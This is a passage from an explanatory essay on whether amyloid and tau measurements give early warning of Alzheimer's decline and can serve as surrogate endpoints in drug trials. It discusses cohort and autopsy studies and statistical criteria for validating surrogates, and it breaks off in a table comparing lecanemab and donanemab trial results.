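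Several findings led them to this order. Between 20% and 40% of cognitively normal older people have substantial amyloid, whereas tangles in people without symptoms are mostly confined to the entorhinal cortex. In repeated scans, amyloid increased only slightly each year, at about the same rate in healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's dementia, while the brain shrank faster in each successive group. From these rates of amyloid build-up, the researchers thought amyloid might begin to accumulate as much as two decades before symptoms.

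This was a hypothesis, pieced together mostly from data on different people at different stages. Three years later, *Update on hypothetical model of Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* (Jack, Knopman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed newer evidence, including a Swedish study of patients with mild cognitive impairment who went on to develop Alzheimer's dementia. Spinal-fluid amyloid was just as abnormal in the 12 patients who were still 5 to 10 years from dementia as in the 28 who developed it within two and a half years, but tau was more abnormal in patients closer to dementia. This matches the invented disease, in which one lesion has already reached its plateau while the other is still rising.

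Families with inherited Alzheimer's provided another check. Carriers of the mutations tend to fall ill at about the same age as their affected parent, so researchers can estimate how many years a healthy carrier has before symptoms begin. When researchers ordered the changes by that estimate, amyloid changed first in the spinal fluid and then on PET, followed by spinal-fluid tau, signs of neurodegeneration and finally symptoms. Repeated amyloid scans of 260 people at the Mayo Clinic also fitted an S-shaped curve, as did scans in an Australian cohort.

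In their 2013 model, Jack and colleagues replaced the single curve for cognition with a broad band, because two people with identical biomarkers can differ greatly in how well they think. Genes, other brain diseases and "cognitive reserve" (the brain's ability to cope with damage) affect when symptoms begin. Even a perfect measurement of amyloid would therefore leave much uncertainty about when a particular person will decline.

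### Tangles without plaques

The order varies from person to person. Crary's *Primary age-related tauopathy and the amyloid cascade hypothesis* describes people whose brains contain tangles essentially identical to those of Alzheimer's disease but no significant amyloid. In this condition, called PART, tangles concentrate in the medial temporal lobe and spread no further than Braak stage IV. Such tangles often cause no symptoms, but 2% to 10% of people with dementia have them without significant amyloid. These patients tend to be very old, are more often women, and have a somewhat milder dementia that mainly affects memory.

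If PART is a separate disease, it does not contradict the claim that plaques come first in Alzheimer's. Some researchers think instead that PART is an early stage of Alzheimer's, and that people with it would have developed plaques had they lived longer. Crary replies that amyloid is less abundant in centenarians, not more. He adds that PART patients with dementia have many ghost tangles and marked shrinkage in a small area of the brain, which looks like the end of a disease rather than the beginning. This is a good argument about those patients, but it is less persuasive for a healthy 70-year-old with a few tangles, who could be at the start of either condition. Crary accepts that nobody can be certain the two are distinct until their causes are known.

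Jack and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two orders. Pathologists using a sensitive stain have found abnormal tau in the brainstem and entorhinal cortex of people as young as six, long before plaques form. In some people, then, tau may come first, at levels that no scan or fluid test can detect. Amyloid arises later and independently, and somehow speeds up the tau, which spreads into the neocortex and becomes detectable. Amyloid would then be the first change that can be measured in a living person, even though abnormal tau was already in the brain.

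PET studies of living people fit this reasonably well. *Tau PET positivity in individuals with and without cognitive impairment* combines 42 cohorts with 12,048 participants. Among unimpaired people, the share with a positive tau scan rose from 1.1% at age 60 to 4.4% at age 80 in those without amyloid, and from 17.4% to 22.2% in those with it. Detectable tau was therefore rare in unimpaired people without amyloid, and most of those with amyloid didn't have it either.

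Some of this pattern may come from how the scans are read. In *Frequency and Clinical Outcomes Associated With Tau Positron Emission Tomography Positivity* (2025), which pooled 21 cohorts, 92% of people with a positive tau scan also had amyloid. But the researchers rated the scans with a method designed to detect Braak stages V and VI, and PART stops at stage IV. Measuring the medial temporal lobe separately can detect more tau. In *Increased Medial Temporal Tau Positron Emission Tomography Uptake*, Costoya-Sánchez, Moscoso and colleagues studied older people with a raised tau signal there and no amyloid.

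An indicator can give early warning if people can measure it before the decline it is meant to predict, even if other abnormalities appear first. But amyloid will miss some cases however early it appears, because in PART a person can develop tangles and memory problems with a negative amyloid scan.

### What happened to healthy people with amyloid?

To test whether a scan predicts impairment, researchers have to scan people who are still well and follow them over time. In *Amyloid and tau PET-positive cognitively unimpaired individuals are at high risk* (2022), Ossenkoppele, Pichet Binette and colleagues followed 1,325 such people from seven cohorts for an average of about three and a half years. The clinicians who diagnosed mild cognitive impairment or dementia did not know the scan results.

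The table covers 1,184 of these people. It leaves out one cohort without formal diagnoses and a small group with tau but no amyloid. A hazard ratio compares how fast two groups progress, counting at each moment only the people who have not yet progressed. The ratios here compare each group with people who had neither protein, adjusting for age, sex, education and cohort.

| First scans | People | Progressed | Stayed unimpaired | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
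|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 781 | 26 (3.3%) | 755 | 1 |
| Amyloid only | 292 | 26 (8.9%) | 266 | 2.4 (1.4–4.3) |
| Amyloid, with tau only in the medial temporal lobe | 51 | 25 (49.0%) | 26 | 14.6 (8.1–26.4) |
| Amyloid, with tau in the temporal neocortex | 60 | 32 (53.3%) | 28 | 19.2 (10.9–33.7) |

Amyloid predicts decline in people who are not yet impaired, so it meets the second condition, but it is a weak predictor over this period. Of the 403 people with amyloid, 320 (79%) stayed unimpaired. Tau was far more informative, since about half of the people with both proteins progressed.

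An alarm based on the amyloid scan alone would have caught 83 of the 109 people in the table who progressed, but also raised 320 false alarms. Requiring tau as well would have cut the false alarms to 54 but caught only 57 of the 109. Of the 52 people it would have missed, 26 had amyloid but no detectable tau when they were scanned. The other 26 had neither protein, so the amyloid alarm would have missed them too.

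Part of tau's advantage may come from people who had already begun to decline. In the group with neocortical tau, those who later progressed averaged 27.8 on the MMSE at the start, against 28.6 for those who stayed unimpaired. Both scores are normal, but the difference suggests that some of the people who progressed were already further along in their decline. Amyloid has the same problem to some extent. In *Amyloid PET predicts longitudinal functional and cognitive trajectories* (2025), which followed 890 people for up to ten years, unimpaired people with more amyloid declined faster but also had lower memory scores at the start.

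The pooled study of 21 cohorts gives similar results over a longer period. An unimpaired person's risk of developing mild cognitive impairment or dementia within five years was 6% with neither protein, 17% with amyloid only and 57% with both. Most people with amyloid alone were therefore expected to remain unimpaired over that period.

*The clinical prognosis of cognitively unimpaired individuals with positive PET biomarkers* (Villeneuve, 2025) reported 2.4 more years of follow-up in a cohort called PREVENT-AD. The share of the amyloid-only group who had progressed rose from 9% to 42%, and everyone who had started with both proteins had now progressed. The amyloid-only percentages fit 3 and then 14 people progressing in a group of 33, which is small enough that the exact figures are uncertain. But a long delay between plaques and symptoms would produce this kind of rise, and a study that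 stopped at the first follow-up would have badly underestimated the risk.

Villeneuve also states that two earlier studies found no increased risk in people with amyloid alone. But one of them, by Ossenkoppele and colleagues, did find increased progression to mild cognitive impairment or dementia, with a hazard ratio of 2.4. It found no clear increase for dementia alone, though only three people in the amyloid-only group developed dementia. The hazard ratio for dementia was 1.6, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.4, which is compatible with no effect or a large one.

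Most of these studies probably overestimate how many people stay well, because people who are starting to struggle tend to drop out. The Mayo Clinic used medical records to follow people who left its Study of Aging, and found that dementia was twice as common among them as among those who stayed. Death creates a separate uncertainty, because some people with amyloid die of something else before symptoms appear, and nobody can know whether they would have developed dementia.

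### The same question from autopsies

*Ante-mortem cognitive trajectories associated with Aβ and tau biomarker profiles* (Rosenich and Lim, 2025) compares the cognitive test scores of 863 people over roughly the last ten years of their lives. All had been cognitively normal when they joined a US study, and all had some disease of the brain's blood vessels, which is common in old age. The paper groups them by whether pathologists later found plaques (moderate or frequent neuritic plaques) and tangles (Braak stage III or above) in their brains.

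| Found at autopsy | People | Normal at last visit | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 176 | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Plaques only | 128 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| Tangles only | 157 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Both | 402 | 37% | 27% | 36% |

People with both plaques and tangles declined fastest. On a combined score for memory and thinking, they declined faster than people with neither by 0.46 standard deviations, and faster than people with only plaques by 0.37. People with only tangles also declined faster than people with neither, by 0.25, though they were the oldest group and may have had other brain diseases that the study did not measure.

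Rosenich and Lim report that the odds of dementia were six to eight times higher in people with both lesions than in the other groups. Those figures are too high because they are ratios of the raw numbers of people with dementia (144 to 21, for example) and don't account for the much larger size of the group with both lesions. Recalculated from the same counts, the odds are about three to four times higher.

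The plaques-only group did about as well as the group with neither lesion. This is compatible with the raised risk in the PET studies, because an autopsy groups people by the lesions they had at death. Someone with amyloid and no tau on a scan at 72 may develop tangles over the next decade, and at death would count as having both. The plaques-only group contains only people in whom tangles never spread that far. They were also younger, averaging 84 at their last visit, compared with 88 for people with both. An amyloid scan can therefore be a useful warning even if plaques without tangles do little harm, because it identifies people in whom tangles are more likely to spread.

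Of the 402 people with both lesions at autopsy, 150 were still unimpaired at their last visit, on average two years before death. This casts doubt on Villeneuve's conclusion that unimpaired people with both proteins on PET *will* become impaired if nothing stops the disease. Some of the 150 may have declined after that visit, and Braak stage III is a lower threshold than a positive tau scan, so the groups aren't equivalent. Still, it seems safer to treat having both proteins as a high risk of impairment than as a certainty.

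### Does amyloid add to what doctors already know?

Older people have more amyloid and more dementia, so part of amyloid's predictive power could reflect age. In the study by Ossenkoppele and colleagues, the people with amyloid alone were on average seven years older than those with neither protein. The researchers adjusted for age when they calculated the hazard ratio of 2.4. When they analyzed age groups separately, the ratio was 2.9 among people in their seventies but 0.9 among those aged 50 to 69. The younger group included only 75 people with amyloid alone, and its interval runs from 0.25 to 3.59, so this is weak evidence. It does fit the idea that amyloid in a 60-year-old rarely leads to symptoms within three or four years.

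Amyloid makes more difference to risk over a lifetime. HealthDay's *MCI, dementia risks up with increasing biological severity of Alzheimer disease* (2025) gives some of the estimates a Mayo Clinic team made using data from 5,858 people. For an unimpaired 75-year-old man with the main risk variant of *APOE*, the lifetime risk of mild cognitive impairment was 56% at an amyloid level of 5 centiloids, 71% at 50 and 77% at 100. For a comparable woman, it rose from 69% to 84% over the same range. Amyloid had a larger effect on lifetime risk than age, sex or *APOE*, but more than half of the men and women in these examples were expected to become impaired even with almost no amyloid. Mild cognitive impairment has many causes, and a negative amyloid scan rules out few of them.

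*Absolute risk of cognitive impairment by AD amyloid stages* (Hu, 2025) found a wider gap in the same cohort. For a 65-year-old woman with the *APOE* variant, the lifetime risk was 41% with low amyloid and 76% with high amyloid. How much the scan adds therefore depends on the starting age, how researchers model the risk, and what else the doctor knows.

Any newer test has to improve on what amyloid alone can predict. One candidate is a blood test for p-tau217, a form of tau with a phosphate group at a particular position. HealthDay's *AAIC blood test detecting p-tau217 levels can predict progression to cognitive impairment* reports that researchers followed 2,684 unimpaired people for a median of 5.4 years, during which 478 became impaired. Each standard deviation increase in p-tau217 multiplied the hazard of impairment by 1.38, and the researchers repeated the analysis adjusting for amyloid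 on PET. The adjusted analysis is the right comparison for someone who already has a scan, but absolute risks are more useful to someone choosing a first test. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) reports that healthy older people with very high p-tau217 had about a one-in-three chance of impairment within five years and a 78% chance within ten.

### How much warning is useful?

The earliest sign gives the most time to act but the least information about when the illness will arrive. Hu estimated that women with high amyloid and the *APOE* variant had a ten-year risk of impairment of 4% at age 65, 29% at 75 and 58% at 85. The lifetime risk for the same 65-year-olds was 76%. Age mattered more than amyloid for ten-year predictions, but less for lifetime ones.

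Tau on PET gives much shorter notice. In the study by Ossenkoppele and colleagues, half of the people with both proteins had progressed within about 43 months. Tau scans are therefore a good way to choose participants for a trial of a few years, as the researchers suggest, because enough of them will decline during the trial for a drug's effect to show. But if a treatment works best before much damage has occurred, as Villeneuve thinks some may, it could already be too late for people with positive tau scans, and amyloid would be the better way to find patients.

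## What must be shown before a measure can replace the outcome?

An amyloid scan can help researchers choose people for a trial even if removing amyloid doesn't help those people. Judging a drug by the scan is riskier, because a measure can predict who will get worse and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment helps. HDL cholesterol is one such measure for heart disease.

Trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive take substantial resources. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that this gives researchers a powerful incentive to look for designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have tried to say exactly when a marker can safely replace the true outcome. They write Z for the treatment, S for the candidate surrogate (the marker) and T for the true outcome.

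### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A marker is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the marker is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so Prentice also gave criteria that researchers can examine with data on individual patients. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write them as four conditions, where f(T | S) means the distribution of the outcome among patients with a given marker value:

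- The treatment affects the marker: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The marker predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- Once the marker is known, the treatment adds no further information about the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last condition, often called full capture, matters most. Suppose patients with a low marker have a 10% risk of decline and those with a high marker have a 40% risk, whether or not they take a drug. The drug raises the share of patients with a low marker from 20% to 60%. The overall risk then falls from 34% to 22%, entirely because patients have moved from the high group to the low one. If the drug also caused strokes that added 5 percentage points to the risk at every marker level, the overall risk would be 27%. Full capture would then fail, even though the drug improved the marker by the same amount.

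Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard full capture is to achieve. Researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be wide enough that the cancers it leaves out hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that an advanced cancer is equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. Widening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

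A marker can also meet the criteria for one kind of treatment but not another. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

Even full capture does not guarantee that a change in the marker means a change in the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, give a hypothetical example of a marker with three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the bad outcome regardless of treatment. Of 500 untreated patients, 50 are at the lowest level, 300 in the middle and 150 at the highest. Of 500 treated patients, 150 are at the lowest level, 100 in the middle and 250 at the highest. The treatment moves many patients out of the middle, but 280 people in each group have the bad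 outcome. Prentice had noticed this possibility and added an assumption to exclude it, which he expected to be harmless in most cases.

The main practical difficulty is establishing full capture, because researchers must show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after they adjust for the marker. A statistically significant remaining effect counts against the marker, but a non-significant one may only mean that the trial was too small. The requirement that the treatment affect the outcome is also awkward, because researchers usually want a surrogate when they do not yet have convincing evidence of such an effect.

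Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many markers would qualify. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Lowering a risk factor may take years to produce its full benefit and may never undo earlier damage. Treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure today can therefore have different risks.

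### The proportion of the effect explained

Since nobody can prove full capture, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the marker accounts for. If β is the effect of treatment on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjustment for the marker, the proportion explained is

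PE = 1 − β_S / β

If the marker fully captured the treatment's effect on the outcome, β_S would be 0 and PE would be 1. Freedman and colleagues proposed accepting a marker if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for PE was above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. In the placebo group, 8.8% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% in the drug group. On the scale of the statistical model, the drug's effect was −0.261, and adjusting for the men's cholesterol levels at one year reduced it to −0.131. Cholesterol therefore seemed to explain half of the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

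The interval is so wide because PE is a ratio, and its denominator, the drug's effect, was only about twice its standard error. Dividing by a number that small and uncertain gives an unstable result. Freedman and colleagues calculated that, even if a marker explained the whole effect, a trial like this would have about a 39% chance of showing that it explained at least half. If the effect were four times its standard error, the chance would be about 92%. Few trials find effects that clear, and a surrogate is less useful in those that do.

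Buyse and Molenberghs had the same trouble with a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. They used the loss of two lines on an eye chart at six months as a marker for the loss of three lines at one year. The two losses were closely related, but the interval around the PE of 0.45 ran from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75.

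The other problem, which more data wouldn't fix, is that PE isn't really a proportion. Suppose a drug prevents 1 point of decline through the marker and causes 0.5 points of decline through a side effect. Its total benefit is 0.5, and its effect after adjustment for the marker is −0.5, so PE is 1 − (−0.5 / 0.5) = 2, and the marker "explains" 200% of the benefit. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) describes a newer version, which divides the effect that passes through the marker by the total effect. This version has a clearer causal meaning, but it still equals 2 in this example.

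Buyse and Molenberghs proposed splitting PE into two quantities. One is the association between marker and outcome among patients on the same treatment. The other is the relative effect, RE = β / α, where α is the treatment's effect on the marker. In the interferon trial, the association was strong and fairly well estimated, but the RE estimate of 0.94 had an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. A single trial also gives only one pair of effects, so researchers who use RE to predict the next trial's result must assume that doubling the effect on the marker would double the effect on the outcome.

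### Individual-level and trial-level association

With many trials, researchers can check that assumption. In the approach that Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues published in 2000, each trial i contributes an effect on the marker, α_i, and an effect on the outcome, β_i. The trial-level R² measures how well one predicts the other across trials:

R²_trial = cov(α, β)² / [var(α) × var(β)]

Here var is the variance, a measure of spread, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The fuller version of the formula also uses each trial's average marker level without the treatment. The individual-level R² has the same form but applies to patients:

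R²_indiv = cov(ε_S, ε_T)² / [var(ε_S) × var(ε_T)]

where ε_S and ε_T are the distances of a patient's marker and outcome from the averages for that patient's own trial and treatment group. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid only if both are close enough to 1.

An invented example shows how the two differ. Three drugs lower a marker by 10, 20 and 30 units. Within every treatment group, each extra unit of the marker goes with exactly 0.05 more points of decline, so R²_indiv is 1. The trials are large enough that chance does not affect the results.

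| Trial | Marker lowered by | Decline expected to be prevented, at 0.05 per unit | Decline actually prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 20 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 30 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The average effects are 20 units on the marker and 0.3 points on decline. Multiplying each trial's two differences from these averages and adding the products gives (−10 × 0.2) + (0 × −0.2) + (10 × 0) = −2. The squared differences add up to 200 for the marker and 0.08 for decline. The trial-level R² is therefore (−2)² / (200 × 0.08) = 0.25.

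This marker perfectly ranks patients on the same treatment, but it would mislead a drug company choosing between drugs, because the drug that lowers it least prevents the most decline. The correlation is −0.5, and squaring it hides the minus sign, so researchers need to check the slope as well as R². Drugs B and C must also have effects that the marker doesn't capture, which worsen patients' outcomes by 0.9 and 1.2 points.

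*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) recounts a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, and the treatments had highly significant effects on shrinkage. But the effects on shrinkage correlated very poorly with the effects on survival. The researchers conclude that individual-level association reflects the natural course of a disease and is useful for managing patients, while trial-level association reflects how treatments work and is needed to predict a treatment's benefit.

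Conversely, a noisy marker may predict single patients badly but still give a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, because averaging over hundreds of patients removes most of the noise.

The best result in the 2000 paper came from four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. Time until the cancer progressed had an R²_indiv of 0.89 with survival time, and R²_trial was 0.94. Four trials are too few for this method, so Buyse and colleagues divided the two larger ones by hospital, which gave 50 data points. Some hospitals had so few patients that chance differences between the treatment arms will push both measures in the same direction, because both come from the same patients, and this can inflate R²_trial. A model that separates chance from real differences between hospitals gave a similar value, 0.95, but its standard error was 0.098 instead of 0.017.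 All 50 data points also came from the same comparison, chemotherapy with or without one extra drug, so there is little reason to expect the relationship to hold for a different kind of treatment.

In the eye-disease trial, again divided by hospital, the marker was the same vision test as the outcome, taken six months earlier. R²_indiv was 0.48 and R²_trial was 0.69. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low, so even an early measurement of the outcome can be a poor surrogate.

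### How large an effect on the marker is enough?

It isn't obvious how high R²_trial must be. Even in the ovarian cancer data, where Buyse and colleagues predicted the survival benefit for eight of the hospitals and trials, no prediction differed significantly from zero. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical quantity, the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a nonzero effect on the outcome.

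To find the surrogate threshold effect, researchers plot the effect on the outcome against the effect on the marker, with one point per trial, and fit a straight line. They then draw 95% prediction limits around the line to show where a new trial's result should fall. The threshold is the effect on the marker at which the limit nearer to "no benefit" crosses zero. A weak relationship or a small number of trials widens the limits and raises the threshold.

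Sometimes there is no threshold. In the example with drugs A, B and C, a new drug that lowers the marker by 20 units is predicted to prevent 0.3 points of decline, with 95% limits from about −3.3 to 3.9. The lower limit stays below zero for every possible effect on the marker, so no reduction would be large enough to justify predicting a benefit.

Buyse and colleagues calculated the threshold for early colorectal cancer in 2008, using ten trials with 10,255 patients. The marker was survival without recurrence. Treatment effects on this marker and on overall survival had a correlation of 0.94, and the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93. A new treatment would have to reduce the hazard of recurrence or death by at least 7% before researchers could predict longer overall survival. Because a new trial measures this effect imprecisely, the whole confidence interval for its hazard ratio should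 lie below 0.93.

The results for advanced disease were less secure. The marker there was survival without progression. Across ten trials with 3,089 patients, the correlation between effects was 0.99 and the threshold was 0.86. One trial of 150 patients had an extreme benefit on both measures. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold to 0.77, so a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression would meet the threshold only if that trial was included. The researchers found no defect that would justify excluding it. When they kept all ten trials but used a method less sensitive to extreme points, the slope of the line fell from 0.81 to 0.45, and the predicted reduction in the hazard of death for the same drug fell from 14% to about 6%.

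Using a threshold also means assuming that future treatments will resemble past ones. The colorectal trials tested conventional chemotherapy, and Buyse and colleagues warned that newer antibody drugs work quite differently. They recommend validating a marker on trials of several treatments with a range of effects, but admit that this is a very demanding standard.

Researchers sometimes accept a marker that falls short of full validation. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) applies criteria that a group called i2TEAMM used for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The marker is minimal residual disease, the cancer cells that remain after treatment. If its trial-level association with the outcome is too weak for full validation, it can still qualify as a "reasonably likely" surrogate, as long as the odds ratio for its individual-level association is clearly above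 3. As drugs A, B and C illustrate, a marker can have an individual-level association with the outcome and still be useless for predicting a drug's benefit, which is a good reason to require confirmatory trials afterwards.

### The surrogate paradox

Judging a treatment by a marker can mistake net harm for benefit, even when raising the marker really does improve patients' outcomes. Suppose each extra unit of the marker improves outcomes by 0.1 points, and a treatment raises the marker by 10 units, for a gain of 1 point. If the treatment also harms patients by 2 points through a route that doesn't involve the marker, the net effect is a loss of 1 point.

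Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) takes its definition from Chen and colleagues and stresses that neither a strong correlation between marker and outcome nor a marker's beneficial causal effect on average rules out the paradox.

The paradox can also occur without a separate harmful route. For example, a treatment might raise the marker by 20 units in half of all patients, with each unit doing 0.1 points of harm. In the other half, each unit would do 0.3 points of good, but the treatment doesn't change their marker. On average, the treatment raises the marker by 10 units and a one-unit rise improves the outcome by 0.1 points, as before. The average effect of the treatment on the outcome is again −1, because it raises the marker only in patients for whom a higher marker is harmful.

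The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People who have survived a heart attack are at greater risk of dying if their hearts often produce extra beats, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The FDA had approved both drugs for their effect on heart rhythm, and CAST tested whether they also prevented deaths. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, so the treatment had succeeded on the marker before the comparison began.

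The investigators stopped giving both drugs early because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs suppressed minor disturbances of heart rhythm but increased fatal ones, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, respectively. Buyse and Molenberghs describe a more than threefold increase in overall mortality, but these final counts give a ratio of about 2.4.

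### Where the marker sits in the causal chain

In the ideal case, the disease harms patients only through the marker, and the treatment affects patients only by changing the marker. In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) used causal diagrams linking disease, marker, treatment and outcome to show how real cases depart from this ideal.

| Causal arrangement | Likely mistake |
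|---|---|
| The disease produces the marker and the outcome separately | Researchers expect a benefit from changing a marker that does nothing |
| The disease causes harm by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the marker | They expect too large a benefit |
| The treatment blocks a harmful route that bypasses the marker | They miss a real benefit |
| The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease | They miss side effects, including fatal ones |

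In CAST, the drugs had fatal effects of their own. If plaques played no causal role in Alzheimer's, the disease would produce amyloid separately from the outcome. Marker and outcome could correlate strongly in untreated patients under all four arrangements, so observing more of those patients can't establish which one applies.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. With higher values being better for both marker and outcome, they are:

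- Within each treatment group, patients with higher marker values tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upwards, or at least never downwards.
- At every marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients.

If the requirements hold, giving untreated patients the outcomes of treated patients with the same marker values can't make the untreated group worse off, and neither can then raising their marker values to those of the treated group. The treatment in the first example of the paradox fails the requirement about equal marker values, because treated patients do 2 points worse than untreated patients with the same marker value.

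These conditions are more lenient than Prentice's full capture, since they allow the treatment to have benefits that the marker misses. But they establish only the direction of the effect, not its size. They also concern averages, not individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that Ma and colleagues have worked out bounds on the proportion of individuals for whom a favourable marker can hide harm. Until outcome data arrive for a new drug, nobody can confirm that treated patients do as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. Researchers can only argue from the drug's biology and from earlier trials of similar drugs.

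### Causal approaches

Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value can mislead, even in a randomised trial. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the drug can change the marker after that. If a drug lowers a marker by 20 units, a treated patient at 50 would have been at 70 without it, and may be sicker in other ways than an untreated patient at 50. The drug could then seem to cause harm by some other route, even if it acts only through the marker. Methods that split a treatment's effect into a part through the marker and a remainder, including the newer version of the proportion explained, must therefore assume that researchers have measured and adjusted for everything that influences both marker and outcome.

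Principal stratification avoids this comparison. Each patient has two possible marker values, one with the treatment and one without, and researchers group patients by the pair. The pair is the same whichever treatment the patient receives, so comparisons within a group are fair. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial protocols, lists two requirements for a valid surrogate under this approach. Causal necessity means the treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the marker. Statistical generalisability means the marker must predict the outcome well in a future trial.

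Researchers see each patient's marker result either with treatment or without it, never both. Suppose 30% of untreated patients and 70% of treated patients have a good result. If the treatment never turns a good result into a bad one, then 30% of patients would have a good result either way, 30% would have a bad one either way, and 40% would have a good one only if treated. But a treated patient with a good result could belong to the first group or the third. Estimating the treatment's effect on the outcome in each group therefore requires further assumptions, for instance that measurements from before the trial can predict the missing result.

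Causal necessity doesn't prevent the surrogate paradox either. The treatment that raises the marker only in people harmed by a higher marker satisfies causal necessity, because it doesn't change the outcome for anyone whose marker stays the same, but it still does harm on average.

An instrumental variable changes the marker, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the marker. A randomised treatment can serve as one if it meets these conditions, and the effect of one unit of the marker on the outcome is then β / α, the same ratio as the relative effect. Unlike simple correlation, this method works even if unmeasured factors influence both marker and outcome. Researchers can check that the treatment changes the marker, and randomisation takes care of shared causes. But the assumption that the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker is much of what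 a surrogate's supporters need to prove.

Comparing several trials can show that an assumption is false. If the drugs affected decline only through the marker, and a unit of the marker had the same value in every trial, each drug would prevent the same amount of decline per unit. Drugs A, B and C instead prevented 0.05, 0.005 and 0.01 points for each unit by which they lowered the marker. With a single trial there is nothing to compare, so the same kind of error can go unnoticed. For the treatment that raises a marker by 10 units and makes patients 1 point worse off overall, the method gives −0.1 points per unit, although each unit does 0.1 points of good.

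## Do amyloid and tau pass that test in drug trials?

Amyloid passes only in part. In trials, antibody drugs that remove more plaque tend to slow decline more, but the relationship is too loose to predict a new drug's benefit from scans with much confidence. Tau tracks symptoms more closely, but there is far less trial evidence on whether lowering it helps. In the CELIA trial, the lowest dose of a tau-lowering drug seemed to help patients most.

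### Antibodies against amyloid

*A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first antibodies (bapineuzumab, crenezumab and solanezumab) hardly changed the amount of plaque on PET and did no better than placebo. Three non-antibody drugs (lanabecestat, semagacestat and verubecestat) also had small effects on amyloid and failed in large trials.

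Solanezumab also failed in people without symptoms. In the A4 trial, people with raised amyloid received the drug or a placebo for 240 weeks. *Trial of solanezumab in preclinical Alzheimer's disease* reports that amyloid rose by 11.6 centiloids on the drug and 19.3 on placebo, so solanezumab slowed the build-up but did not reverse it. Scores on a set of cognitive tests fell by 1.43 points on the drug and 1.13 on placebo. The 0.30-point difference favoured placebo, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.82 in favour of placebo to 0.22 in favour of the drug.

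None of these drugs removed much plaque, so their failure is weak evidence about whether removing plaque would help. We would expect them to fail if amyloid were a good surrogate, because a drug that barely changes a good surrogate should barely change the outcome.

Lecanemab and donanemab removed far more plaque, and both slowed decline. The amyloid figures below come from the review *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease*. The donanemab columns cover only people with low or medium tau at the start of the trial.

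| | Lecanemab | Placebo | Donanemab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 18 months | 18 months | 76 weeks | 76 weeks |
| Change in amyloid (centiloids) | −55.5 | +3.6 | −88.0 | +0.2 |
| Worsening on the CDR-SB (points) | 1.21 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.88 |

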